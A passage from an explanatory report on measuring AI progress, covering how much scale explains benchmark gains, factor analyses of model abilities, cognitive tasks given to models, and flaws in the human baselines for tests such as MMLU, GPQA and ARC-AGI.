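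Pachocki attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automated research. gw (2026) gives a more ordinary version of this explanation in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread. In this version, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated improvements and chips at once. If so, the sudden fall is mostly delayed progress, and the average slope over the whole period is a better guide than the slope in 2026. Neither Pachocki nor gw says how much of the fall came from compute and how much from better methods.

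### Practice on the task and help from software

Scores can also rise because developers train models for the kind of task in the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt compared more than 50 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. Newer models scored higher than older ones with the same pre-training compute, but this advantage largely disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same additional training on material suited to each test, such as multiple-choice questions. The newer models had apparently seen more of this kind of material during their original training.

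Such practice differs from contamination because it need not involve the actual test questions, much as a student might prepare by working through old exams. But it means that part of the measured growth in efficiency on these two tests came from better preparation for them. The experiment used models from before reasoning training became widespread, and nobody has repeated it on the frontier models of 2026. The effect has probably grown since then, because reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems is very intensive practice. Ho and colleagues note that their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so the index may overstate progress on tasks that are hard to check with a program.

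Changing the harness can change a model's score without any further training. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on a harness with OpenAI's own context management, software that keeps, condenses or drops parts of a long session when it no longer fits into the model's memory.

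Both scores came from the same parameters, so training compute can't have caused the 37-point difference between them. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models. Few published scores are checked this way. The index takes many of its scores from outside sources, and Ho and colleagues say that these sources generally don't use the same harness for every model. If harnesses have improved along with models, some of the rise in the index is due to better harnesses, but nobody has measured how much.

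### The share of scale

Scale in the narrow sense, meaning more parameters, text and compute for pre-training, probably accounted for somewhat more than half of the rise between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Epoch puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 65 times GPT-3's. If efficiency tripled each year in the nearly three years between the two models, compute accounts for about 58% of the combined growth in compute and efficiency, measured on a log scale. OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's training compute, but if it were half or double Epoch's estimate, the share would still be between 53% and 61%.

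Scale has very likely accounted for less than half of the rise since GPT-4. The gain from GPT-4o to o3, 22 points at almost constant loss, is more than half as large as the 41-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Pre-training can account for at most the remainder, some of which is due to better algorithms and further reinforcement learning. The 47% from the worked split is therefore better treated as an upper limit for these years than as a central estimate. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would have about five times GPT-4's compute, which would add only 6 or 7 points at the Llama slope.

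In the wide sense, scale also includes the compute used for reinforcement learning and for answering, and it can account for a much larger part of the rise since 2024. Companies rarely publish either quantity, so we don't know how much larger. Scale can't account for the whole rise, because someone had to find the training method before using more compute on it could help. GPT-6 Astra's higher score in less time on OSWorld 2.0 also suggests that methods are still improving.

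The narrow share also leaves out scale's indirect contribution. Pachocki writes that GPT-4 was already good at using a chain of reasoning, and this led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that a model occasionally finds, so the same training would probably have achieved much less with a model as weak as GPT-3.

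## What do psychologists' methods show about larger models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number, which makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists have studied whether this is true of people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. Psychologists have also developed laboratory tasks that show the kinds of mistakes people make. Researchers have applied both the study of test scores and these tasks to language models to see whether abilities grow together with scale and whether larger models behave more like people.

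### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why many test scores are correlated.

1. Collect every model's score on every test and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests.

2. Assume that one factor lies behind all the scores and estimate each test's loading, which is the correlation between that test and the factor. If two tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings.

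3. Compare these products with the real correlations. If they differ too much, add another factor. A common check, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it explains more than the matching factor in random data of the same size.

4. Name each factor after the tests that load on it most strongly, and calculate each model's score on it.

If three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor, the correlations between them should be the products of each pair of loadings, which are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor explains, so the factor explains 81%, 64% and 49% of the variation in the three tests, or 65% on average. The calculation produces only numbers, so a factor's name is the researchers' own interpretation.

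Psychologists say there is a general factor when all the tests correlate positively and one factor explains a large share of the variation in scores. In people, this factor usually explains 40–50% of the variation.

### One factor or three?

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models, with between 0.4 and 530 billion parameters, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of tests. Three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, explained 82% of the variation in results. Comprehension covers tasks such as summarising an article, and reasoning covers mathematics and abstract patterns. Language modelling is close to what the loss in scaling laws measures.

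Larger models scored higher on all three factors. The correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. With only 29 models, the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.46 to 0.85 for comprehension and 0.19 to 0.73 for reasoning), so the difference is weak evidence that comprehension improves more with size. Instruction tuning correlated positively with reasoning (0.44) and negatively with language modelling (−0.50). The negative correlation is plausible because instruction tuning trains a model to do something other than continue ordinary text.

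The reasoning factor depends heavily on two versions of InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by post-training GPT-3. They scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it. The next best model scored 1.0, and the original GPT-3 of the same size scored about zero. The factor may mostly separate two models with unusually good post-training from the rest. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly. Burnell and colleagues found similar factors with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, but they used the same 29 models.

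Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one dominant factor in a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, which left 591. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and a general factor explained 66% of the variation. The researchers had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, but the analysis that included all four produced negative variances, which are impossible. The final statistical model kept only one narrower factor, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

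The general factor was stronger in models than in people partly because the tests were more reliable. They had a median of 300 questions, and a model doesn't get tired. The average correlation was lower for the six shortest tests, at 0.63. The tests were also quite similar. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, and none measured spatial ability, which broad intelligence tests for people include.

Ilić and Gignac found that scores on the general factor correlated at 0.54 with parameter count. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. The slowdown is weaker evidence of diminishing returns than it seems, because they plotted scores against parameter count rather than its logarithm. An increase from 1 to 10 billion is tenfold, while one from 30 to 80 billion is less than threefold, so scaling laws would predict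 a smaller gain from the second. Only ten of the models had more than 80 billion parameters.

The knowledge and reading factor correlated at only 0.11 with model size. This is consistent with the evidence that larger models know more, because the factor covers only the variation in knowledge scores that the general factor doesn't explain. The general factor already includes most of the benefit of size.

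Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the analysis with 156 models and ten newer benchmarks, including competition mathematics, programming and work with long documents. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variation. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, to 0.94 on the hardest part of GPQA. The factor alone implies a correlation of about 0.72 between those two tests.

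The two larger studies are good evidence that scores on standard benchmarks rise together. They may disagree with Burnell and colleagues largely because they used different tests. HELM included next-token prediction, which instruction tuning can make worse, and the later collections did not. A single index can therefore summarise ordinary benchmark scores fairly well, but it would miss any ability the benchmarks don't test.

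### Why a general factor means less among models

A general factor can arise among models for reasons that hardly apply to people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Models also learn from overlapping internet text, and companies work to raise their models' scores on well-known benchmarks. Any of these could make scores on different tests rise together without a single underlying ability.

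Size can have the same effect. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models of equal size, but each has a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of size. Across models of all sizes, the two skills will then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. To remove the influence of size from a correlation, researchers can use the formula

r = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛ × r₂ₛ) / √((1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²))

r₁₂ is the correlation between the tests, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with size. If the tests had a correlation of 0.73, like the average in the study of 591 models, and each had a correlation of 0.8 with size, only 0.25 would be left.

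The general factor in real models' scores remains after correcting for release date. Krakauer found that one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks. It still explained 77% after he removed the linear trend over release dates. Improvement over time therefore accounts for some of the shared variation, but probably not most of it. The rest could come from differences in training data and post-training among models released at the same time.

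Kearns argues that when researchers leave model size out of a factor analysis, the dominant factor is little more than a proxy for size. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two stages.

1. Use size to predict a model's abilities, while allowing models of the same size to differ.

2. Use those abilities to predict its test scores, with an allowance for measurement error in each test.

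Ordinary factor analysis uses only the second stage. The method that Ruan and colleagues used to forecast scores also summarises benchmark results as abilities, but it doesn't allow for measurement error, so a faulty answer key can distort its estimates. Kearns applied all three methods to leaderboard results on BBH, the set of hard reasoning tasks. The dominant factor disappeared under his method, which fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity and predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method.

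This is a good reason to include size in the analysis, but it doesn't show that models have no general ability. If larger models are better at almost everything, size and general ability rise together, and the statistics can't show which one accounts for the variation they share. The controlled scaling experiments are better evidence of what size causes.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has begun to weaken as models specialise. On four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. The last figure is very weak evidence, because random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component of roughly 60%. Krakauer acknowledges that so few models can't confirm a second factor. The 75% that Haznitrama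 and colleagues found comes from 156 models and gives little sign that the general factor has broken up, although it is not directly comparable because they used different benchmarks and a different method.

His other evidence is that, after he removed the main component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24. But all five tests have almost the same weight in that component, so removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to nearly zero. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. MATH, a set of competition problems, still correlated positively with GPQA, as did the school mathematics test GSM8K with the programming test HumanEval. This might reflect a real difference between hard reasoning and routine procedures, although 19 models are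 too few to be confident.

### Do larger models make the same mistakes as people?

Two people can get the same test score while making quite different mistakes. Psychologists therefore often compare conditions within a task, such as items with and without a distraction. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 such tasks to text and gave them to 54 open-weight models from 23 families, with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. The tasks cover working memory, control of attention, memory for lists and events, understanding of other people's beliefs, and judgement of one's own accuracy. The team compared the models with human data from earlier studies, mostly records of individual participants.

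In the n-back task, a person sees a series of letters and reports when the current one matches the letter a fixed number of places earlier. In the two-back version, the third letter in the series G, V, G is a match. Some letters are lures, which appeared recently but in the wrong position. Both people and models report more false matches for lures than for other letters, so the models could look human-like if researchers reported only that comparison.

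People reported a false match on 7.1% of ordinary letters, and models did so on 32.8%. Models also reported a match almost as often for lures as for true matches. The gap was 5 percentage points, compared with 37 for people. The models could see all the earlier letters, so forgetting can't explain their errors as it might a person's. Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis found in 2025 that models can fail the n-back task because they misunderstand it.

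The false-alarm rate was still about 42% among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. All nine answered directly, whereas three smaller models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, wrote out a chain of reasoning first. Only those three separated true matches from lures better than people did. This suggests that working through the sequence matters more here than having more parameters, although the three models also differ from the others in their training.

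The results were different on the Stroop task. In the original version, a person sees a colour word such as "red" printed in blue ink and has to name the ink colour. The text version replaces the ink with a colour label. When the word and the colour conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, while models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. On these conflicting items, models answered with the written word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. In models with at least 27 billion parameters, accuracy fell by about 9 points on average, much closer to the 5-point fall for people.

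The table compares eight of the tasks. The last column is the human value plus the average gap that Hou and colleagues report for large models.

| Task and measure | People | All 54 models | Nine models of at least 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-back: false matches on ordinary letters | 0.071 | 0.328 | 0.422 |
| Stroop: extra errors when word and colour conflict | 0.051 | 0.371 | 0.094 |
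| Flanker: extra errors when neighbouring symbols conflict with the central one | 0.059 | 0.125 | 0.159 |
| Digit span: accuracy repeating digits forwards minus accuracy backwards | 0.047 | 0.419 | 0.198 |
| Operation span: letters recalled after checking equations | 0.763 | 0.582 | 0.906 |
| Go/no-go: responses when the rule is to do nothing | 0.214 | 0.254 | 0.000 |
| False belief: predicting where a mistaken person will look | 0.983 | 0.772 | 0.905 |
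| Confidence: how well it separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.714 | 0.573 | 0.688 |

Large models were closer to people than the average model was on the Stroop, digit-span, false-belief and confidence measures, but further from people on n-back and flanker. These averages are imprecise because they cover only nine large models. For example, the 95% interval for their excess false-alarm rate on n-back runs from 0.095 to 0.644.

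Better performance can make a model less like a person. In the go/no-go task, for example, people responded to 21% of the items they should have ignored, partly because the original task required them to react quickly. None of the large models made that mistake. On seven of the 13 tasks, over 70% of models were more than one human standard deviation from the human average. This distance did not shrink consistently as models got larger.

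Overall performance was closely tied to size. When Hou and colleagues reduced the 13 performance scores to their main dimensions, the first explained 39% of the variation between models and correlated at 0.797 with the logarithm of parameter count. After they removed the influence of size from every task, the first dimension still explained 27%, so size accounts for only part of the general tendency to do well. The 39% is much lower than the 66–75% on standard benchmarks, probably because Hou and colleagues' tasks are more varied.

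Psychological categories did not help explain the scores. The team tested whether a model's results on two working-memory tasks, for example, helped predict its result on a third, after allowing for the first dimension. The team's five categories reduced the prediction error by 3%, but about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. The test could probably have detected groups about as distinct as those in people, because in a simulation with such groups, the real categories usually did better than nearly all random ones. A low n-back score is therefore a poor reason to conclude that a model has weak working memory in general. A similar question applies to Zhou and colleagues' ability scales, because a scale can describe what a task requires of people without corresponding to a separate ability in models.

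The confidence results depend partly on how researchers measure confidence. In 41 models that answered directly, the probabilities assigned to the two possible answers separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.763, compared with 0.569 for the confidence the models stated in words and 0.714 for humans. The probabilities apparently contained useful information about the models' accuracy that the stated confidence didn't reflect.

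None of the human participants took the text versions, which is the main limit on all these comparisons. The original Stroop task measures response time and errors, but the text version has no time limit and measures only errors. In a word-list task, people had to remember the list, while the models could still see it. The study tested no closed models, so it provides little evidence about the best models of 2026. The n-back gap between models and people is hard to dismiss, because the models had the easier version of the task, but the exact differences from people are much less certain.

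### When people take the same tests

Haznitrama and colleagues gave people the same versions of three tests that they gave the models, although only 11 people took two of the tests and nine took the third. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models of late 2025.

In the spatial memory test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens. A token never returns to a box where it has already appeared, so a good player tracks which boxes could still hold one. The score is the share of tokens found, reduced for avoidable mistakes such as reopening a box known to be empty. Models saw the full history of moves at every turn. People played with the history and also without it, which is how the original test works.

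| Version | People without history | People with history | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, easy | 0.929 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Text, hard | 0.838 | 0.970 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Images only, easy | 0.957 | 0.992 | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.630 |
| Images only, hard | 0.891 | 0.957 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.005 |

On the hard text version, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly outperformed people who had to rely on memory, but did clearly worse than people who, like the model, could see the history. The second comparison is fairer if the aim is to test reasoning about the boxes. On images, people with the history outperformed all three models on the hard version. Claude scored close to zero mainly because it often named boxes that did not exist or gave answers the software couldn't read, so the score is weak evidence about its memory.

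The gap between text and images was just as clear on Raven's matrices, a test in which a person finds the rule behind a grid of patterns and fills in the missing one. On a text version made of letters, digits and symbols, people solved 43% of the multiple-choice problems and GPT-5 solved 54%. With pictures, the human average from an earlier study was 81%, while the best of the ten models, Qwen3-VL-235B, solved about 49%. A claim that models exceed people at abstract reasoning could therefore hold for only one version of the test. Most models reached the human range only on the third test, in which a player sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning.

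Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the memory and card tests were hardest. People largely agreed with one another, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two participants. The two most capable models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had a pattern similar to people's, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79, while the other eight models had correlations near zero or negative. Much of this may come from better vision, since a model that can't read the pictures will fail even the picture versions that people find easy. Because the companies don't publish the size of either model, the result can't show that more parameters caused the resemblance.

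## Where do the human scores come from?

Machine learning researchers conventionally consider a problem solved once a system beats a human baseline, as Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate AI. The human score therefore matters as much as the model's. But some of the best-known human scores come from only a handful of people, and one is an estimate that no group of people ever achieved.

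### MMLU and MATH

The usual expert baseline for MMLU is 89.8%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, estimated it from the accuracy of 95th-percentile candidates on real exams, because many of the questions come from practice material for those exams. On the US medical licensing exam, this is about 87%. Where they had no such data, they made an "educated guess". The 89.8% therefore describes an imaginary team with a top candidate for every subject. A single person would almost certainly score lower, since someone who excels in medicine will probably do much worse in law.

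The same paper reports a score of 34.5% for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Corrected for guessing, that is 0.13, compared with 0.86 for the expert estimate. In 2022, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, almost twice the crowd workers' score but 22 points below the expert estimate, so whether it exceeded human performance depended on which group it was compared with.

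The two human scores usually quoted for MATH, a set of competition problems, are 40% and 90%, and each comes from one person. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) reports how six university students did on 20 randomly chosen problems, with one hour and no calculator. They solved 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 problems, an average of 72%. The 40% is the score of a computer science doctoral student who doesn't like mathematics, and the 90% is that of a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who made only small arithmetic errors.

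With 20 problems, luck has a large effect on each score. The 95% interval runs from about 22% to 61% for the doctoral student and from about 70% to 97% for the medallist. The time limit of three minutes per problem probably lowered the scores. The researchers say an expert could in theory reach 100% with enough time.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which has collected human scores for many benchmarks, lists the 40% and 90% scores under MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the set. It notes that the students were given problems from all five levels. Most of the students would probably have scored lower on Level 5 alone.

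### Selection in GPQA Diamond

The human scores for GPQA, the graduate-level science test, come from two groups. The experts had or were working towards a doctorate in the question's subject, while the skilled non-experts had or were working towards one in a different subject and could search the web. On Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, the experts scored 81.2% and the non-experts 21.9%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing.

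The non-experts' score is so low partly because their answers helped decide which questions entered Diamond. According to Vals AI, a company that tests models, a question qualified if the expert validators answered it correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. The non-experts' score on Diamond therefore could not exceed 33%. The rule for experts must have been somewhat looser in practice, since they would otherwise have scored 100%.

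A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Steel.dev, which publishes benchmark results, reports that experts scored 65% and non-experts 34% on the wider set of GPQA questions. Suppose all the questions are equally hard and each non-expert has a 34% chance of answering any given question correctly.

1. All three non-experts fail on 0.66³, or 29%, of the questions.

2. Exactly one succeeds on 3 × 0.34 × 0.66², or 44%.

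3. The rule keeps both groups of questions, 73% of the total. On these, the non-experts' average score is 0.44 / (3 × 0.73), or 20%.

The score falls from 34% to 20% even though the remaining questions are no harder than the ones removed. If the same people answered new questions of the same kind, they would score 34% again. Real questions differ in difficulty, so some of the fall to 21.9% is probably because the remaining questions are harder, but selection alone could produce a fall of that size.

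The same process raises the experts' score, because it favours questions they got right by luck as well as questions they understood. OpenAI later recruited its own experts with doctorates, whose answers played no part in choosing the questions, and they scored 69.7% on Diamond. Selection may not explain the whole 11.5-point gap, since the two groups may also have differed in knowledge or effort. Even so, 69.7% is the better estimate of how a new group of experts would do.

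People who quote these figures often mix them up. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page wrongly credits the 69.7% to the original paper. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts the 65% and 34% scores from the wider collection next to the 198 Diamond questions. Readers can therefore find three expert baselines for Diamond, one of which comes from the wider collection.

### How a group reaches 100%

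In the ARC-AGI tests, the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The official leaderboard lists a human score of 100% for the second version, ARC-AGI-2, but the average person who took it scored far lower.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 people and kept a task only if at least two of them solved all or part of it within their first two attempts. The 100% means that every task in the final test met this standard. Many tasks will meet it even if most people fail them. If nine people try a task and each has a 60% chance of solving it, independently of the others, then the chance that at least two succeed is

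1 − 0.4⁹ − 9 × 0.6 × 0.4⁸ = 0.996

| Chance that one person solves the task | Chance that at least two of nine do |
|---|---|
| 20% | 56% |
| 40% | 93% |
| 60% | 99.6% |

People's results aren't really independent, because some tasks are hard for almost everyone. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post that examines the human data, more than 300 candidate tasks had fewer than two solvers. The researchers left these tasks out of the evaluation sets, so a human score of 100% was certain in advance. A few very hard tasks will also have got through by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task, there is still a 26% chance that at least two people in a group of nine will solve it.

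The average human score depends on which attempts are included.

| Average | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 75% | Attempts on the selected tasks, averaged by task |
| 62% | All 13,405 attempts in the experiment, including those on rejected tasks |
| 60% | The figure on ARC Prize's website, which doesn't make clear which tasks it covers |
| 53% or lower | An estimate for the tasks on which the leaderboard ranks models |

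The last figure comes from the forum post. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each of these tasks solved it. The estimate depends on how many people tried each task. If it was eight, the average would be 60%, the same as on the website.

The leaderboard's human score for the first version, ARC-AGI-1, is 98%, which is the score of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. The second version is harder, although this score makes it look slightly easier for people. *H-ARC* (2024) found that crowd workers averaged only 64.2% on the first version's public evaluation tasks, although 790 of the 800 public tasks were each solved by at least one person.

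The third version, in which people play small games, has a similar gap. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one game with only two wins in 12 plays. Across 12 of the listed games, people won 68 of 151 plays (45%), and each game had at least two wins.

A panel score is useful for showing that people can solve the tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the testing of the second version as a way to ensure "100% solvability". But a model's score comes from a single system that has to attempt every task, so the average person is a closer comparison than a panel that gets credit for a task when any two members solve it.

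### Nine people

SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many of them trick questions. Its human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that they outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%.

How precise the baseline is depends on how much the nine people differed. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin of error would be

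2.31 × 10 / √9 = 7.7 points

The 2.31 is the usual multiplier for a sample of nine. The average score of similar people could be anywhere from about 76% to 91%, so a gap of 1.8 points would be almost no evidence of whether they or Claude Fable do better. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about a hundred people.

This calculation accounts only for chance variation in who took part. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page reports that the nine people answered only some of the questions, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. The margin is also valid only if the nine were a random sample of the people they are meant to represent.

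### Pay, time and practice

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023), an early critique of human baselines, examined two well-known sets of language tests, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. The best systems of the time outscored people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks.

Workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, one of the reading tests, and $23.75 on six of the other tasks. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that the low pay may explain part of the gap between people and systems on ReCoRD. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by paying another group more.

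People also answered far fewer questions than the systems did. On BoolQ, the human score of 89.0% comes from 100 questions, about 3% of the test. This small sample gives a margin of error of about 6 points, so the best system, at 92.4%, could easily be ahead only because of which questions people answered.

Researchers also combined people's answers in different ways. For Word in Context, they averaged individuals' scores. For most of the other tasks, they took a majority vote, which can be much more accurate than a typical voter. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 94% of the time. On six tasks, the developers admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in a practice round, which raises the baseline further. For SQuAD's first version, researchers marked one person's answer against other people's answers, which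 might themselves be wrong, and this probably lowered the baseline.

The collection by General-Purpose AI Policy Lab shows how much newer baselines vary as well.

| Test | Human score | How it arose |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95.6% | Majority vote of five crowd workers |
| OSWorld, a test of computer use | 72.4% | Computer science students who didn't know the software |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 35% | Problems solved by teams totalling 40 strong students and specialists, pooled, with 4.5 hours and internet access |
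| VPCT, a test with pictures | 100% | Three volunteers |

The OSWorld students would probably have done better with some practice. FrontierMath's 35% human score is pooled across teams, so no single team needed to solve that many problems. The tools people are given can matter just as much. In the spatial memory test by Haznitrama and colleagues, people did better when they could see the history of moves.

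Pay incentives can also lower human scores. The ARC-AGI-2 participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. As the forum post points out, they could earn more by skipping hard tasks quickly. Chollet and colleagues counted any view of a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so the averages probably understate what the same people could have done with more patience.

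### The bar exam and the wrong comparison group

A human baseline can be misleading even when it comes from thousands of motivated people. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it said the model had scored in about the top 10% on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* traces this ranking to the results of the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where GPT-4's score of 297 would have been at the 90th percentile.

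Eric Martínez, then a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that February was the wrong exam to use. Most people who take it have already failed in July, and they tend to score lower than other candidates. He estimated that the same score would fall at about the 68th percentile among July candidates, about the 62nd among first-time test takers, and slightly below the 50th among those who passed.

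The researchers who made the original comparison reject his conclusion. But the July group is clearly better for comparing GPT-4 with a typical candidate, because it isn't made up mostly of people who have failed before. The group that passed is better still for comparing GPT-4 with qualified lawyers. GPT-4's score is the same in each comparison, so its fall from the top tenth to the middle comes entirely from which test-takers it is compared with.

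### How often researchers report a baseline

Many benchmarks have no human score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 32.4%, about 144 papers, compared the results with a human baseline. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often can't tell whether a small difference could be due to chance.

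According to General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary of their 2025 paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues concluded that existing human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. They propose a checklist for researchers who produce or report baselines.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, has similar requirements. Developers should state the human participants' qualifications, how they were recruited, and any differences between the human test and the model's. If developers summarise the human results with something other than the average or the measure used for the model, they should explain why. Following that last rule would have made the 100% on ARC-AGI-2 much easier to interpret. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports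 from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

### When a rough baseline is good enough

One reply to these criticisms is that the flaws don't consistently favour the models. Low pay, short time limits and unfamiliar software understate human ability, while majority votes, panels and selecting questions that experts got right overstate it. Tedeschi and colleagues themselves conclude that there was no real evidence in 2023 that models were superhuman, but that nobody could claim the opposite either.

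But errors in both directions don't necessarily cancel out. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the Rosetta scale, which Ho and colleagues had built to compare models across benchmarks. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked as more capable than experts in a field. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but had long been hard for models, while the experts had taken difficult science tests. The expected order appeared only after the lab removed eight benchmarks. Even then, most groups had only two to four scores.

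The exact baseline matters little when the gap is large and the baseline describes the right people. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis, which is 15 points above even the inflated expert score of 81.2%. Using 69.7% instead makes the lead larger, so the model is ahead of the experts who took that test either way. But a large lead over non-experts doesn't show that a model has matched experts. A model could beat MMLU's crowd workers by 40 points and still be well below the expert estimate.

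The further apart the reasonable human baselines for a test are, the larger the gap between a model's score and a human score has to be to be meaningful. On GPQA Diamond, the expert baselines differ by about 12 points. On ARC-AGI-2, the baselines range from about 53% for an average person to 100% for the panel, so a version of Google's Gemini that scored 85% was far above the average person but well below the panel.

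## On which tests do the best models exceed the human score?

The best models of 2026 score above the human baseline on most tests of written questions that have one. The table covers well-known question-answering, puzzle and computer-use tests. The early scores for MMLU, MATH, GPQA and MMMU come from the papers that introduced those tests.

| Test | Human score | Early model score | When models passed it | Recent high score |
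|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (language tasks) | 89.8, crowd workers | About 70 (2019) | By early 2021 | 90.3 (2021) |
| MMLU | 34.5%, crowd workers; 89.8%, estimate for top exam candidates | 44% (GPT-3, 2020) | 2020; December 2023 | Above 90% (several models, 2026) |
| MATH | 40% and 90%, one person each | 7% (2021) | The 90% in 2024 | 95% (o1, 2024) |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.7% and 81.2%, two groups of experts | 39% (GPT-4, 2023) | Both in late 2024 | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
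| MMMU (college questions with pictures) | 88.6%, best human expert | 56% (GPT-4V, 2023) | Not by February 2026 | 88.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98%, one person | About 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 2026 | 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 53–60%, average person; 100%, panel | Under 5% (2025) | Average person between December 2025 and February 2026 | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
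| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 100%, panel | Under 1% (March 2026) | Not by September 2026 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | None | About 5% (July 2025) | No comparison possible | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | None | Under 10% (early 2025) | No comparison possible | 65.0% with tools (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) |
| OSWorld | 72.4%, computer science students | About 12% (2024) | First half of 2026 | 85.4% (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) |
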